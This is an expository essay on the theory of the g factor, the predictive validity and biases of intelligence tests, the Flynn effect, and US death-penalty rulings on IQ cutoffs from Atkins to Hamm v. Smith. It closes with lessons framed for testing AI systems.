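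But g's defenders have not agreed on what the cause is. Spearman proposed mental energy, and later researchers have proposed mental speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of nerve cells. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that such things play a major role in intelligence, but report that none is generally agreed to be the single source of g. Tredoux puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence at about 0.4 among adults, which would leave most of the variation unexplained. Kovacs and Conway think that naming the factor has given psychologists an "illusion of explanation". Saying that the tests correlate because of g explains little, since analysts calculate g from those correlations.

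### Thurstone's abilities and Carroll's hierarchy

L. L. Thurstone, who had doubted in 1921 that anyone had measured intelligence itself, came to think that one factor was usually too few. *The Vectors of Mind* (Thurstone, 1934) generalised Spearman's method to any number of factors. Thurstone compared choosing factors to describing a particle's motion, which a physicist can do with one arrow along its path or with two or three along fixed axes. In the four-test example, we can replace g with two independent factors and set each test's loading on each factor to its old loading divided by √2. Vocabulary then loads 0.57 on each factor and number series 0.49, and the two factors together still give a correlation of 0.56, so we cannot tell from the table how many factors there "really" are.

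Thurstone also complained that researchers got single factors by discarding tests that spoiled the fit, so that the remaining tests had one factor in common. Several such batteries might each yield a g, but in Thurstone's thought experiment, one factor could not account for a mix of tests from all of them, and there was no statistical basis for choosing one battery's g as the general one. He preferred to recognise several related abilities, such as verbal and arithmetical ability. He still accepted a common factor as a legitimate idea and thought the positive correlations were enough to justify it.

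Thurstone's abilities correlate with one another, so an analyst can factor the abilities themselves and again find a general factor, one level up. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, has this structure, with individual tests at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and g at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned and can use), processing speed and short-term memory. Carroll reached his version by reanalysing more than 460 datasets. The model is now a common framework for test design, and one proposed definition of AGI uses its list of abilities.

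A hierarchy accommodates both Spearman and Thurstone, but it does not establish whether the top level, g, is a cause. Horn, one of the psychologists the model is named after, rejected g and regarded it as a mixture of distinct abilities. *More than "just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem. Among the broad abilities, fluid reasoning is almost indistinguishable from g, but among individual tests, those of vocabulary and knowledge have the highest loadings on g. Both can be true because a test's loading on g is its loading on its broad ability times that ability's loading on g. If a pattern puzzle loads 0.6 on fluid reasoning, which loads 1.0 on g, the puzzle's loading on g is 0.6. If a vocabulary test loads 0.8 on knowledge, which loads 0.85 on g, its loading on g is higher, at 0.68. Sarraf and colleagues suspect that there are two general factors,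 one that causes scores and one that only summarises them, but theirs is one of several proposals.

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould took the dispute to the general public in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused intelligence testers of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. On his account, they calculated a number from correlations, came to believe that it stood for something in the head, and ranked people by it. He relied on Thurstone's demonstration that other sets of factors fit the same data equally well. Carroll (1995), a specialist in factor analysis, replied in a retrospective review of the book. According to Quillette's *The Mismeasurements of Stephen Jay Gould* (2019), an article very hostile to Gould, Carroll showed that Gould had understood neither the purpose of factor analysis nor how to interpret its results.

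Gould's charge of reification is fair against anyone who infers a physical cause from the correlations alone. It doesn't apply to someone who uses g as a summary, or who treats it as a hypothesis and looks for other evidence. It also doesn't show that g is unreal, since temperature was real before anyone could define it. Tredoux adds that Thomson's thousands of processes are just as unobserved as Spearman's g, so concern about reification is no reason to prefer them.

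### Mutualism and process overlap

Two newer theories are attempts to explain what happens in the mind to make test scores correlate. Van der Maas and colleagues introduce theirs with an analogy to lakes. If lakes with clean water also tend to have more fish and more kinds of plant, a single factor of lake quality may fit the data. But the plants, fish and water may help to sustain one another, so a biologist would not look for a substance called lake quality.

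They propose that mental abilities grow in the same way. A better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. In their model, which they call mutualism, each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off. Its final level is its own natural limit plus a contribution from every other ability. In the main simulation there are 16 abilities, each contribution is 0.05 of the other ability's level, and the average limit is 3. An average person ends up at 12 on each ability, because 3 + 0.05 × 15 × 12 = 12. Raising one of that person's limits by 1 raises the final level of that ability by 1.14 and of each of the other 15 by 0.19.

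The researchers simulated 1,000 people whose limits on 16 abilities were unrelated to one another. When the abilities did not help one another, the correlations between them were close to zero. When they did, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. The researchers got almost the same result when they removed the mutual help and gave the limits a common source, as in Spearman's theory.

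Mutualism can explain why test scores in the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18, while scores at 11 predict them fairly well. In the model, an ability's starting level has no effect on its final level, and differences in how far abilities can grow show up only as they develop. The model also implies that the general factor should strengthen during childhood. In *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), Gignac tested this using data on 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. He found only a weak rise up to about age ten, and most or all of it seemed to come from differences in the number of tests each age group took. He treated this as a failure to confirm mutualism, but noted important limitations in the study.

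Kovacs and Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they think that different tests draw on overlapping sets of processes, but they add that the overlap is greatest among executive processes, which keep attention on a goal and shut out distraction. In a word-span test, a person memorises a list of words. In a reading-span test, the person reads sentences and remembers the last word of each, which takes the same memory but more control of attention. Reading-span scores predict intelligence better than word-span scores do.

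In Thomson's model, a strong process can make up for a weak one because the score is a sum, but in process overlap theory, executive processes are a bottleneck. Someone who cannot stay focused will fail verbal and spatial problems alike, however good their vocabulary or sense of shape. For someone who focuses easily, the result depends on more specific skills. This would explain why correlations between tests are weaker among high scorers, and why people's worst performances are more closely related to g than their best. It may also explain why repeating digits backwards, which takes more mental control, correlates more strongly with g than repeating them forwards. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, stress that there are several executive processes, so the bottleneck is not g under another name. The theory's weak point, which Kovacs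 and Conway acknowledge, is that researchers still define those processes only in broad terms.

### Does every battery give the same g?

Thurstone's objection that each set of tests defines its own general factor is easier to test than any claim about causes. Wendy Johnson and colleagues gave three batteries of tests to one group of people and reported in 2004 that the three g factors correlated perfectly. Their follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (2008), compared five batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen and found that most of the g factors correlated at 0.95 or more. The exceptions, the lowest of which was 0.77, all involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which has only four, very similar kinds of pattern puzzle. Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues compared six children's tests in *Are the general factors from different child and adolescent intelligence tests the same?* (2013) and found three correlations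 above 0.95 and two of 0.89 and 0.92.

Two test batteries with enough variety give nearly the same g, but a narrow battery may give a different one. The kind of content can matter too. Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues (2012) compared the general factor in cognitive tests with the general factor in school achievement tests and found an average correlation of 0.83, which means the two are closely related but not identical.

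These findings address much of Thurstone's complaint, but they don't show that g is a single cause. In Thomson's model, the g from any broad battery reflects the same total of 10,000 processes, so g factors from different batteries would also correlate perfectly. Kovacs and Conway, who reject the idea of a general ability, cite the 2004 result as evidence that IQ is not an arbitrary mixture.

The correlations are also between factors, which exclude whatever is peculiar to each test. People's actual scores agree less well. Suppose two batteries each contain four tests with the loadings in the worked example, and both measure exactly the same g. Their total scores would correlate at only 0.75, which is the square of the summed loadings (2.6² = 6.76) divided by the variance of the total (9.02). With twelve such tests in each battery, the correlation rises to 0.90. Even if Spearman were entirely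 right, the choice of battery would still affect which side of a cut-off some people fall on.

### When the cause matters

Psychologists call a measure reflective if its scores reflect an underlying cause, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer reflects temperature, and formative if it combines separate measurements. Kovacs and Conway's example of a formative measure is socioeconomic status, which combines income, education and social position. Nobody has a high income because of their high socioeconomic status. In 1950 Thomson wrote that he would have no quarrel with factors if their users admitted that factors might be no more real than "an index of the cost of living". He accepted that g might still be useful and influential in people's lives.

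A college that uses a total test score to choose students can ignore the dispute about g as long as the total predicts how well students do, the test stays the same and new applicants resemble earlier ones. Employers and unions similarly tie wages to a cost-of-living index without believing that a single force sets the prices of bread and rent.

Someone who wants to change the score, rather than just use it, needs to know which explanation of g is right. If g is a cause and a school finds a way to raise it, pupils should improve on every test in proportion to that test's loading on g. If Thomson is right, lessons improve the processes they exercise, and scores rise only on tests that use those processes. If mutualism is right, help with one ability may spread to the others, but this will take years of development.

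The cause also matters when a publisher replaces part of the test. Swapping vocabulary for pattern puzzles loses only some precision if every item reflects one thing, but it changes what the score measures if the score is an index, much as dropping rent would change a cost-of-living index.

The dispute over g matters most when the test-taker is unlike the people whose scores produced the correlations. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that even a real cause of differences between people need not describe what goes on inside any one of them. The correlation of 0.48 between vocabulary and block puzzles means that, across a population, people with larger vocabularies tend to be better at the puzzles. A computer program could have a larger vocabulary than any human and still be unable to do the puzzles. Programs might have a general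 factor of their own, but researchers would have to establish that from the scores of many programs, because the human correlations do not guarantee it.

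## How useful did intelligence tests turn out to be?

An intelligence test is useful if its scores predict something people care about, whatever causes those scores. This is easier to check than any theory of g. Researchers give people the test and compare their scores with how they later do.

### School

Binet designed his scale for schools, and later intelligence tests have predicted school results better than they have predicted other outcomes. After *The Bell Curve* (1994) set off a public row in the United States about intelligence and social class, the American Psychological Association appointed eleven psychologists to establish what researchers knew. Their report, *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1996), puts the correlation of IQ scores with school grades at about 0.50 and with total years of education at about 0.55.

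A correlation of 0.50 between test scores and grades means that the scores account for 25 per cent of the variance in grades. If both follow a bell curve, two-thirds of children with above-average scores get above-average grades, compared with half if scores and grades were unrelated. This helps in making predictions about thousands of children. But among children with identical scores, grades still vary 87 per cent as much as they do among all children, because persistence, interest and teaching also matter. Japanese and Chinese pupils knew far more mathematics than American pupils with similar test scores.

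IQ scores are fairly stable. In one study that tested the same children every year, scores at age 12 correlated 0.89 with scores at 18. But the children's IQs changed by an average of 7 points between 12 and 17, and some changed by as much as 18.

Correlations like these can be too high if researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. A common warning sign is that small studies report stronger effects than large ones. A German review of studies on intelligence and grades seemed to show the reverse, and people on social media concluded that psychologists were hiding evidence of how much intelligence matters. Masaryk University's *Are scientists sabotaging intelligence research?* (2026) describes a reanalysis by the psychologist Hynek Cígler, who found no relation between a study's size and its result. The German researchers had compared each correlation with its margin of error, which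 automatically gets smaller as a correlation gets stronger.

School results do little to answer Akbay's charge of circularity, since testers built the tests to agree with teachers.

### Work

The best-known estimate of how well intelligence tests predict job performance fell by about two-fifths in 2022, although the tests had not changed. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing staff and put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered that estimate to 0.31.

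The difference comes mainly from a statistical correction for range restriction. Suppose a firm hires the top half of its applicants by test score and later compares the hires' scores with their supervisors' ratings. The low scorers are missing, so the correlation is weaker than it would be among all the applicants. The hires' scores are 0.6 times as spread out as the applicants' scores, and a standard formula uses that ratio to estimate the correlation in the full pool. It would raise a correlation of 0.20 to about 0.32.

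In about 80 per cent of the studies, however, researchers tested people who already had the job. Their employers had hired them on some other basis, such as an interview, so many low scorers were among them. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the spread of scores usually shrinks by less than 10 per cent in such cases, which leaves little to correct. Earlier reviewers had applied the large correction from studies that followed applicants to every study. If five studies each find a correlation of 0.20 and only one followed applicants, correcting all five raises the average to 0.32, but correcting only that one raises it to 0.22.

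Sackett and colleagues admit that they had used the old method and taught it to their students. In a 2023 follow-up, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues report that some practitioners were relieved because they had never managed to match the older, higher figures in their own firms.

Other specialists reject the revision. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran argue in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* that the correction is appropriate for studies of existing employees too, and that the test predicts performance about as well as psychologists had thought. Other critics point out that range restriction can be substantial in these studies under some conditions. Sackett and colleagues agree, but say this happens only when the test correlates above 0.70 with whatever the employer originally used to select applicants, and the employer hired no more than one applicant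 in ten. They think few of the studies meet both conditions.

Sackett and colleagues make a stronger case against applying one correction to every study than their critics make for it. But their figure of 0.31 is deliberately cautious rather than exact, because they left correlations uncorrected wherever they had no sound basis for estimating range restriction.

At a correlation of 0.51, about 67 per cent of people with above-average scores are above-average workers, and at 0.31 about 60 per cent are. A large employer gains something in either case. Employers also rarely rely on one test. Sackett and colleagues' revisions lowered the average correlation for many combinations of tests, interviews and other methods only from 0.51 to 0.47. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, replaced mental ability tests as the best single predictor.

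### Health and survival

On 4 June 1947, teachers across Scotland gave a 45-minute reasoning test to 70,805 children born in 1936, about 94 per cent of those at school. *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* (Calvin, Batty and colleagues, 2017) matched the scores of 65,765 of them to death records up to December 2015, by which time 25,979 had died.

Their results are hazard ratios, which compare death rates among people of the same age and sex. A ratio of 0.75 for heart disease means that people who scored 15 IQ points higher had a 25 per cent lower death rate from it.

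| Cause of death | Hazard ratio for each 15 IQ points |
|---|---|
| Respiratory disease | 0.72 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.75 |
| Stroke | 0.76 |
| Injury | 0.81 |
| Smoking-related cancers | 0.82 |
| Dementia | 0.84 |
| Other cancers | 0.96 |

Family background appears to explain only a small part of why children who score higher tend to live longer. When Calvin and colleagues adjusted for fathers' occupations, overcrowding at home and similar differences in a representative subsample of about 5,000 children, the associations weakened by only 10 to 26 per cent. In a separate Scottish sample, adjusting for smoking and adult occupation weakened them by 16 to 58 per cent. Scores had almost no association with deaths from cancers unrelated to smoking, which also suggests that smoking is part of the explanation.

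This is much better evidence against circularity than school grades are, because nobody chose the 1947 questions to predict deaths from stroke. It doesn't establish what the test measured, though. Higher scorers may have understood medical advice better or found safer jobs, or their scores may have partly reflected good physical health.

The predictions are also weak for any one person. According to *Childhood IQ and survival to 79*, those still alive had averaged 38.4 marks out of 76 on the test and those who had died had averaged 34.7, a difference equivalent to about 3.5 IQ points. If we picked one person at random from each group, the survivor would have had the higher score only about 57 per cent of the time.

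### What the experts agreed on

Members of the 1996 task force had very different ideas about intelligence. Robert Sternberg thought standard tests measured only one of its three main aspects, and Stephen Ceci criticized the whole testing approach. Both signed the task force's unanimous report, which included the correlations above. In it, Neisser and colleagues acknowledged that no definition of intelligence was universally accepted, but wrote that such disagreements "are not cause for dismay" because research rarely starts from an agreed definition.

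A larger survey had similar results. In 1984, Snyderman and Rothman sent a questionnaire to 1,020 psychologists, educational researchers and other specialists, and received 661 completed replies (*Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing*, 1987). Fifty-three per cent said that experts agreed on which kinds of behaviour count as intelligent, and 39.5 per cent said that they did not.

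When Snyderman and Rothman listed possible elements of intelligence, at least 96 per cent of respondents chose abstract reasoning, problem solving and the capacity to acquire knowledge. They disagreed about what else belonged. Seventy-seven per cent chose adaptation to one's environment, which Sternberg and others regard as the point of intelligence, but three-quarters of those respondents thought the usual tests failed to measure it adequately. Sixty per cent chose creativity, and 88 per cent of them thought the tests failed to measure that adequately. Most respondents nevertheless wanted schools and colleges to go on using tests about as much as they already did. They were less keen on using tests for hiring and promotion, and they thought schools often ignored measurement error when comparing pupils' scores.

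Later surveys are less informative because few people answered them. Rindermann, Coyle and Becker (2013) invited 1,237 people to take their *2013 survey of expert opinion on intelligence*, but 228 took part and only 70 finished. Respondents split about 54 to 46 on whether "intelligence" and "cognitive ability" mean different things.

Rindermann, Becker and Coyle (2016), in *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence*, asked the same kind of experts why average scores differ between countries, and used the answers of 71 people. The respondents were supposed to divide the explanation among 15 causes, but their percentages added up to 440 on average before the researchers rescaled them. Respondents disagreed most about genes, which got an average of 17 per cent with a standard deviation of 24 points. These figures are the opinions of a small, self-selected group, so they are very weak evidence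 about the causes.

### The Flynn effect

Average scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. Two large reviews cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* put it at about three IQ points per decade, though it was not steady and has recently reversed in several countries.

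The rise in scores is easy to miss because publishers periodically re-norm the test, which means they give it to a new sample and set that sample's average to 100. People who average 100 on a newly normed test would average about 106 on one with norms 20 years old.

Six points matter a great deal near a cut-off. About 2.3 per cent of people score below 70 on a test with up-to-date norms, but only about 0.8 per cent do when the norms are 20 years old. A new edition can therefore nearly triple the number of people below the cut-off without any change in their abilities, which is why lawyers in American death-penalty cases argue over whether to correct old scores.

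In 1952, 0.38 per cent of Dutch test takers scored above 140. By 1982, 9.12 per cent did on the same norms. A 20-point rise in the average is enough to explain this increase. Lewis Terman had used a cutoff of roughly 140 to select children for a famous study of genius. Flynn pointed out that so many high scorers should have brought the Netherlands a spectacular cultural renaissance, which plainly had not happened. He concluded that test takers had become better at solving abstract problems, a narrower skill than intelligence. Neisser and colleagues thought that the growing complexity of daily life or better nutrition might be responsible, but considered the question unresolved.

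### When the same score means different things

Flynn's puzzle is partly about measurement invariance, the condition that a test score means the same thing in each group being compared. If a test is invariant, two people of equal ability should expect equal scores even if they belong to different groups.

The four tests in the earlier example show one way to check. If a new generation were one standard deviation higher on g and the tests still worked the same way, its average scores should rise in line with the tests' loadings, by 0.8 standard deviations for vocabulary, 0.7 for number series, 0.6 for block puzzles and 0.5 for digit memory. If vocabulary instead rises by 0.1 and block puzzles by 1.0, something other than g has changed, perhaps because children now grow up with similar puzzles, and the total score no longer means the same thing for both generations.

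Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested for invariance more thoroughly in *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?* (2004). They compared the scores of an older and a younger generation in five datasets, and invariance failed in all five. The gains were therefore not simply gains in the abilities the tests were supposed to measure, although comparisons within one generation could still be sound.

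Comparisons between cultures raise the same problem. Neisser and colleagues describe a study in which Zambian and English children copied patterns in three materials. The Zambian children did better with wire, which they were used to, and the English children did better with pencil and paper. The two groups did equally well with clay. A test using only pencil and paper would have made the English children seem better at copying patterns in general.

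The fiercest dispute has been about the scores of Black and white Americans. In most older studies the average score of Black Americans was about 15 points lower, although the gap seemed to be narrowing by 1996. The task force found that the tests did not underpredict how well Black students would do at school and college. But accurate prediction doesn't prove that a test measures the same thing in both groups. An English-language reasoning test may correctly predict that a child newly arrived from Peru will get low marks in an English-speaking school, while badly underestimating how well the child reasons. The experts Snyderman and Rothman surveyed were asked about underestimated ability, not prediction, and they rated the tests as somewhat biased against Black Americans.

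The task force found no good evidence that unfamiliar wording, white examiners or similar features of the tests explained much of the gap, and said its cause was unknown. The little direct evidence on whether genes contributed did not support the idea. The Flynn effect had shown that changes in environment could shift a population's average score by at least as much as the gap.

### Eugenics and immigration

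Many early testers ignored these difficulties. In 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham used the US Army's wartime test results to rank European "races", with "Nordic" people at the top, and warned that immigration was lowering American intelligence. But in the same results, immigrants who had lived in the United States longer scored higher, which strongly suggested that he was wrong. Brigham concluded that the newer arrivals were inferior, although the obvious alternative was that earlier arrivals had had more time to learn English and American ways.

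Congress passed a law in 1924 that sharply cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Historians disagree about how much the tests influenced it, since hostility to these immigrants predated the tests. The law stayed in force even after Brigham wrote in 1930 that existing tests could not support comparisons between national and racial groups, and that his own study had been "without foundation".

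The Scottish survey that later proved so useful to medical researchers also originated in eugenics, the movement to improve populations by controlling who had children. According to *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence*, the Eugenics Society was one of two bodies that urged Scottish researchers to test the country's 11-year-olds in 1932 and again in 1947. The researchers feared that intelligence was falling because less intelligent parents had more children. They used the same test both times and found that the average score had risen. Re-norming the test in between would have hidden the rise.

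### Conditions for success

Intelligence tests worked best under five conditions, which can also serve as a checklist for tests of AI systems:

- **A large and fairly stable population to norm against.** An IQ has meaning only as a position among similar people. Human populations change slowly enough for a publisher to keep up by issuing new norms every decade or two.
- **Test takers whom nobody built to pass the test.** Schooling improves scores and some children get coaching, but parents and teachers mostly have other aims. If a child has memorised the answers, a high score no longer shows how the child would handle an unfamiliar problem.
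- **Outside outcomes to check scores against.** Psychologists could compare scores with school grades, supervisors' ratings and death certificates. Brigham had no comparable check on his claim about the effects of immigration.
- **Periodic revision.** Publishers had to replace old questions and norms, and researchers had to correct their own claims, sometimes after decades of relying on them.
- **Uses that tolerate error in single cases.** An employer that hires 500 people can benefit from a test that is wrong about many of them, because the gains outweigh the mistakes. When a contract depends on a single verdict about a single system, there are no other cases to make up for a wrong one.

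## What happened when courts and statutes relied on IQ scores?

In 2002 the US Supreme Court barred states from executing people with intellectual disability. Since then, courts have had to use IQ scores as evidence in deciding whether individual prisoners have that condition. Psychologists have a reliable test that bears on the question, but lawyers dispute where the condition begins. These cases are the closest precedent for a trigger that depends on an AI system's test results.

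### From Atkins to Moore

Daryl Atkins abducted, robbed and shot a US airman. At his sentencing, one psychologist put his IQ at 59, and another testified that he was of at least average intelligence. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that executing a person with intellectual disability violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on "cruel and unusual" punishment. The justices reasoned that such people are less able to foresee consequences and control their impulses, so they are less to blame and the threat of execution does less to deter them. The Court also noted that they are more likely to confess to things they did not do.

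The Court did not define the condition, but it cited clinical definitions with three parts: intellectual functioning well below average, serious difficulty with everyday skills (adaptive deficits), and onset in childhood. It left the states to decide how to enforce the ban. Clinicians set the cutoff for intellectual functioning about two standard deviations below the mean, an IQ of roughly 70, and lawyers soon began to dispute that number.

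In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Florida's use of an approximate IQ cutoff of 70 for intellectual disability as an exact one. Freddie Lee Hall had taken nine IQ tests in 40 years and scored between 60 and 80. A Florida court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, which left seven between 71 and 80. Florida's judges then refused to consider other evidence of disability, although Hall's teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled.

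The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that Florida's courts were wrong to treat an IQ score as conclusive, when clinicians would look at other evidence, and to treat an imprecise measurement as exact. A score of 71 represents a range of about 66 to 76 at 95 per cent confidence, since results vary with the test taker's health, practice on earlier tests, the examiner's manner and lucky guesses. If a prisoner's score falls within the test's margin of error, the state must let the prisoner present other evidence. The Court noted that Florida could not identify any medical professional who supported its rule.

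But Hall's lawyers did not object to states that set a strict limit at 75. A prisoner who scores 76 in such a state is in much the same position as one who scored 71 in Florida, except that the higher limit already allows for measurement error.

In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped courts from avoiding the ruling by using facts about one prisoner to narrow a test's margin of error. Texas judges had kept two of Bobby Moore's seven IQ scores, a 74 and a 78. The 74 had an error range of 69 to 79, but the judges decided that his real IQ was in the upper part of that range because he might have been depressed during the test and had a motive to do badly. The Supreme Court held that the Texas court had to consider Moore's everyday functioning because the range reached 70. The Texas court also had to judge that functioning by current medical standards, instead of the list of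 factors that Texas judges had written in a 2004 opinion. That opinion cited Lennie from Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as someone Texans might agree to spare from execution.

### Joseph Smith's five scores

Hall and Moore had each taken several tests, but the Court did not explain how to combine multiple scores. It faced that question in the case of Joseph Clifton Smith, who killed Durk Van Dam during a robbery in Alabama in 1997. Alabama requires a prisoner to prove that his IQ is more likely than not 70 or below. Smith had taken five tests and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74.

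The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted Smith's test history in *Smith v. Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections* (2023). Smith scored 75 in third grade, and after more testing his school put him in a class for children with learning disabilities. He scored 74 in sixth grade, and by seventh grade the school had found him eligible for its programme for children with intellectual disability. A psychologist who tested him after the murder recorded a score of 72 and described him as "barely literate". Smith's expert and Alabama's expert obtained scores of 78 and 74 for a federal hearing in 2017.

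Nobody had much reason to think Smith was faking his low scores. When he scored 72 in 1998, evidence of intellectual disability could hurt a defendant as easily as help him, because a jury might take it as a sign that he would be dangerous in the future. After 2002 a low score could save his life, but his two later scores were higher, averaging 76, compared with 73.7 for the first three.

The trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Alabama called *Smith v. Campbell* (2021) "a close case." Alabama's expert, Glen King, pointed out that different examiners had tested Smith under different conditions over many years and always scored him just above the range for intellectual disability. The judge agreed that this counted against Smith, but not enough for her to ignore measurement error. She therefore considered his everyday life and found serious deficits in social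 skills, self-direction, independent living and practical schoolwork.

She wrote that this finding largely came down to which expert she believed. She preferred Smith's experts, partly because King had criticised a test of living skills that he himself had relied on in an earlier case. She ruled that Smith was intellectually disabled and set aside his death sentence.

### Two ways to read the same scores

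If each of the five tests has a reliability of 0.97, the standard error of measurement is 15 × √0.03, or about 2.6 points. That is a little more than the 2.16 and 2.30 points the justices quoted in *Hall* for two leading tests, and a little less than the 3 points Smith's 1998 examiner used. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 5.1 points, on either side of a score.

| | Score | 95 per cent interval |
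|---|---|---|
| Third grade | 75 | 69.9 to 80.1 |
| Sixth grade | 74 | 68.9 to 79.1 |
| 1998 | 72 | 66.9 to 77.1 |
| Smith's expert | 78 | 72.9 to 83.1 |
| Alabama's expert, 2017 | 74 | 68.9 to 79.1 |
| Average of the five | 74.6 | 72.3 to 76.9 |

A judge who considers each score separately finds four whose intervals extend below 70, so lets Smith present other evidence. A judge who averages the scores first gets a much narrower interval, because independent errors partly cancel out. The standard error of the average is 2.6 / √5, or about 1.2 points, and the whole interval lies above 70, so Smith's claim fails if the scores alone can settle the matter. Either judge could defend their method, because the justices had looked at single scores in *Hall* and *Moore*, and averaging repeated measurements is elementary statistics.

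The standard of proof also matters. If we consider only Smith's score of 72 and assume that errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 22 per cent chance that his true score is 70 or below. That is enough if a prisoner has to show only that his IQ could be that low, but not if he must show that it probably is.

The choice of confidence level can change the outcome. King reported that the 95 per cent interval for Smith's score of 74 ran from 70 to 79, while the 90 per cent interval ran from 71 to 78. The justices had not specified a level in *Hall*. Based on the score of 74 alone, a judge would have to hear more evidence at the 95 per cent level but could stop at the 90 per cent level.

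The average looks more decisive than it should, because the calculation assumes that the errors in the five scores are independent. On that assumption, the chance that Smith's true score is 70 or below is less than one in 25,000, and no sensible clinician would be that sure. With King's five examiners, some errors are independent, such as those from a bad night's sleep or an unfriendly tester. Other errors can affect every test. The 1998 and 2017 scores came from two editions of the same adult test, the WAIS, which could share a flaw, and practice on earlier tests may have raised later scores. The majority in *Hall* had warned that a consistently flawed test, or one given in a consistently flawed way, can produce similar scores repeatedly.

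If the five errors tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the average widens to between 70.7 and 78.5, which is still above 70. An error that shifts all the scores in the same direction is a bigger problem because averaging doesn't reduce it. If all five scores were 2.5 points too high, the interval would start at 69.8.

Outdated norms cause this kind of error because of the Flynn effect. The usual correction subtracts 0.3 points for each year since the publisher normed the test. The norms for the 1998 test were about 20 years old, so the 72 becomes 66. Those for the 2017 test were about ten years old, so the 74 becomes 71. Together, these corrections lower Smith's average to 72.8, with an interval of 70.5 to 75.1. If the other three scores each lose just one point, the lower end of the interval falls below 70. The trial judge declined to make the correction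 because no higher court required it and King had testified that the research on it conflicted. She noted, however, that it would probably have lowered Smith's scores.

### Hamm v. Smith

The Eleventh Circuit upheld her decision in 2023. It seemed to reason that Smith met the IQ requirement because the range around his lowest score extended down to 69. In *Hamm v. Smith* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back and asked whether the appeal judges were applying that as a general rule or had weighed all the evidence. Ten days later the appeal judges replied that they had taken a "holistic approach". Alabama reprinted their opinion in the *Appendix* (2025) to its next appeal.

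Alabama argued in its petition, *Hamm v. Smith* (2025), that five IQ scores are more accurate than one and that courts should take this into account. The Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether and how courts may consider "the cumulative effect of multiple IQ scores" (U.S. Supreme Court, *Hamm v. Smith*, 2025).

*Court appears divided on whether lower courts properly found death row inmate* (Howe, 2025) describes several approaches to weighing IQ scores that were raised at the hearing in December 2025. Elena Kagan suggested that one score with a range reaching 70 should be enough for a court to consider other evidence. Neil Gorsuch would have given states some leeway, provided that they did not treat one score in the low 70s as decisive or use outside facts to outweigh a low score. The federal government's lawyer said that judges could consider other evidence but must then ask whether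 it outweighed all the scores together. Alabama argued that the highest score should count for more because tests are more likely to underestimate people than to overestimate them. According to Law360's *High Court Mulls IQ Standards In Death Penalty Cases*, Chief Justice John Roberts replied that this might look "a little results-oriented".

On 21 May 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* by five votes to four without deciding the question before it. In an unsigned order, the Court said only that it should not have taken the case, without explaining why. The four dissenters are named, so The New Republic infers that Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett voted with the three liberal justices. The lower courts' ruling stands, and Alabama cannot execute Smith.

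Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote that she had voted to dismiss partly because everyone in the case agreed that the Constitution does not dictate a formula for evaluating several IQ scores. Alabama had suggested at least five (the median, the average, a composite score, the overlap between error ranges, or the highest score alone) but did not insist on any of them. None of the experts at the trial had used one, and even King had looked at all the evidence and relied on clinical judgement. Lower courts were not in conflict, and Smith's lawyers had found only 43 cases in twelve years in which judges evaluated several scores. She also defended the trial judge, who had listened to the experts and reached a plausible conclusion about a question of fact.

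Samuel Alito wrote the main dissent. He accepted several methods as sound, including a composite score, the median, and an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. He would let a court reject the claim without considering everyday functioning if any of these gave a result above 70 after allowance for error. He objected mainly that the lower courts had relied on the bottom of the range around Smith's lowest score, although a true score is more likely to lie near the middle of a range than at its edge. He imagined a pupil who takes twelve tests and scores in the 80s or higher on eleven and 71 on the other. A court that looked only at the lowest score would have to keep considering that pupil's claim.

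Alito was right about the statistics of a single low score, and right that "could be 70" is a different finding from "is 70". He was less convincing when he argued that higher scores deserve more trust because anxiety, tiredness and faking lower a score while nothing inflates one. Practice, lucky guesses and outdated test norms can inflate a score, and the Court had listed practice and guessing in *Hall*. Sotomayor cited an association of disability specialists, which had told the Court that when all of a person's scores fall close to the cutoff, the true score may be lower than any of them.

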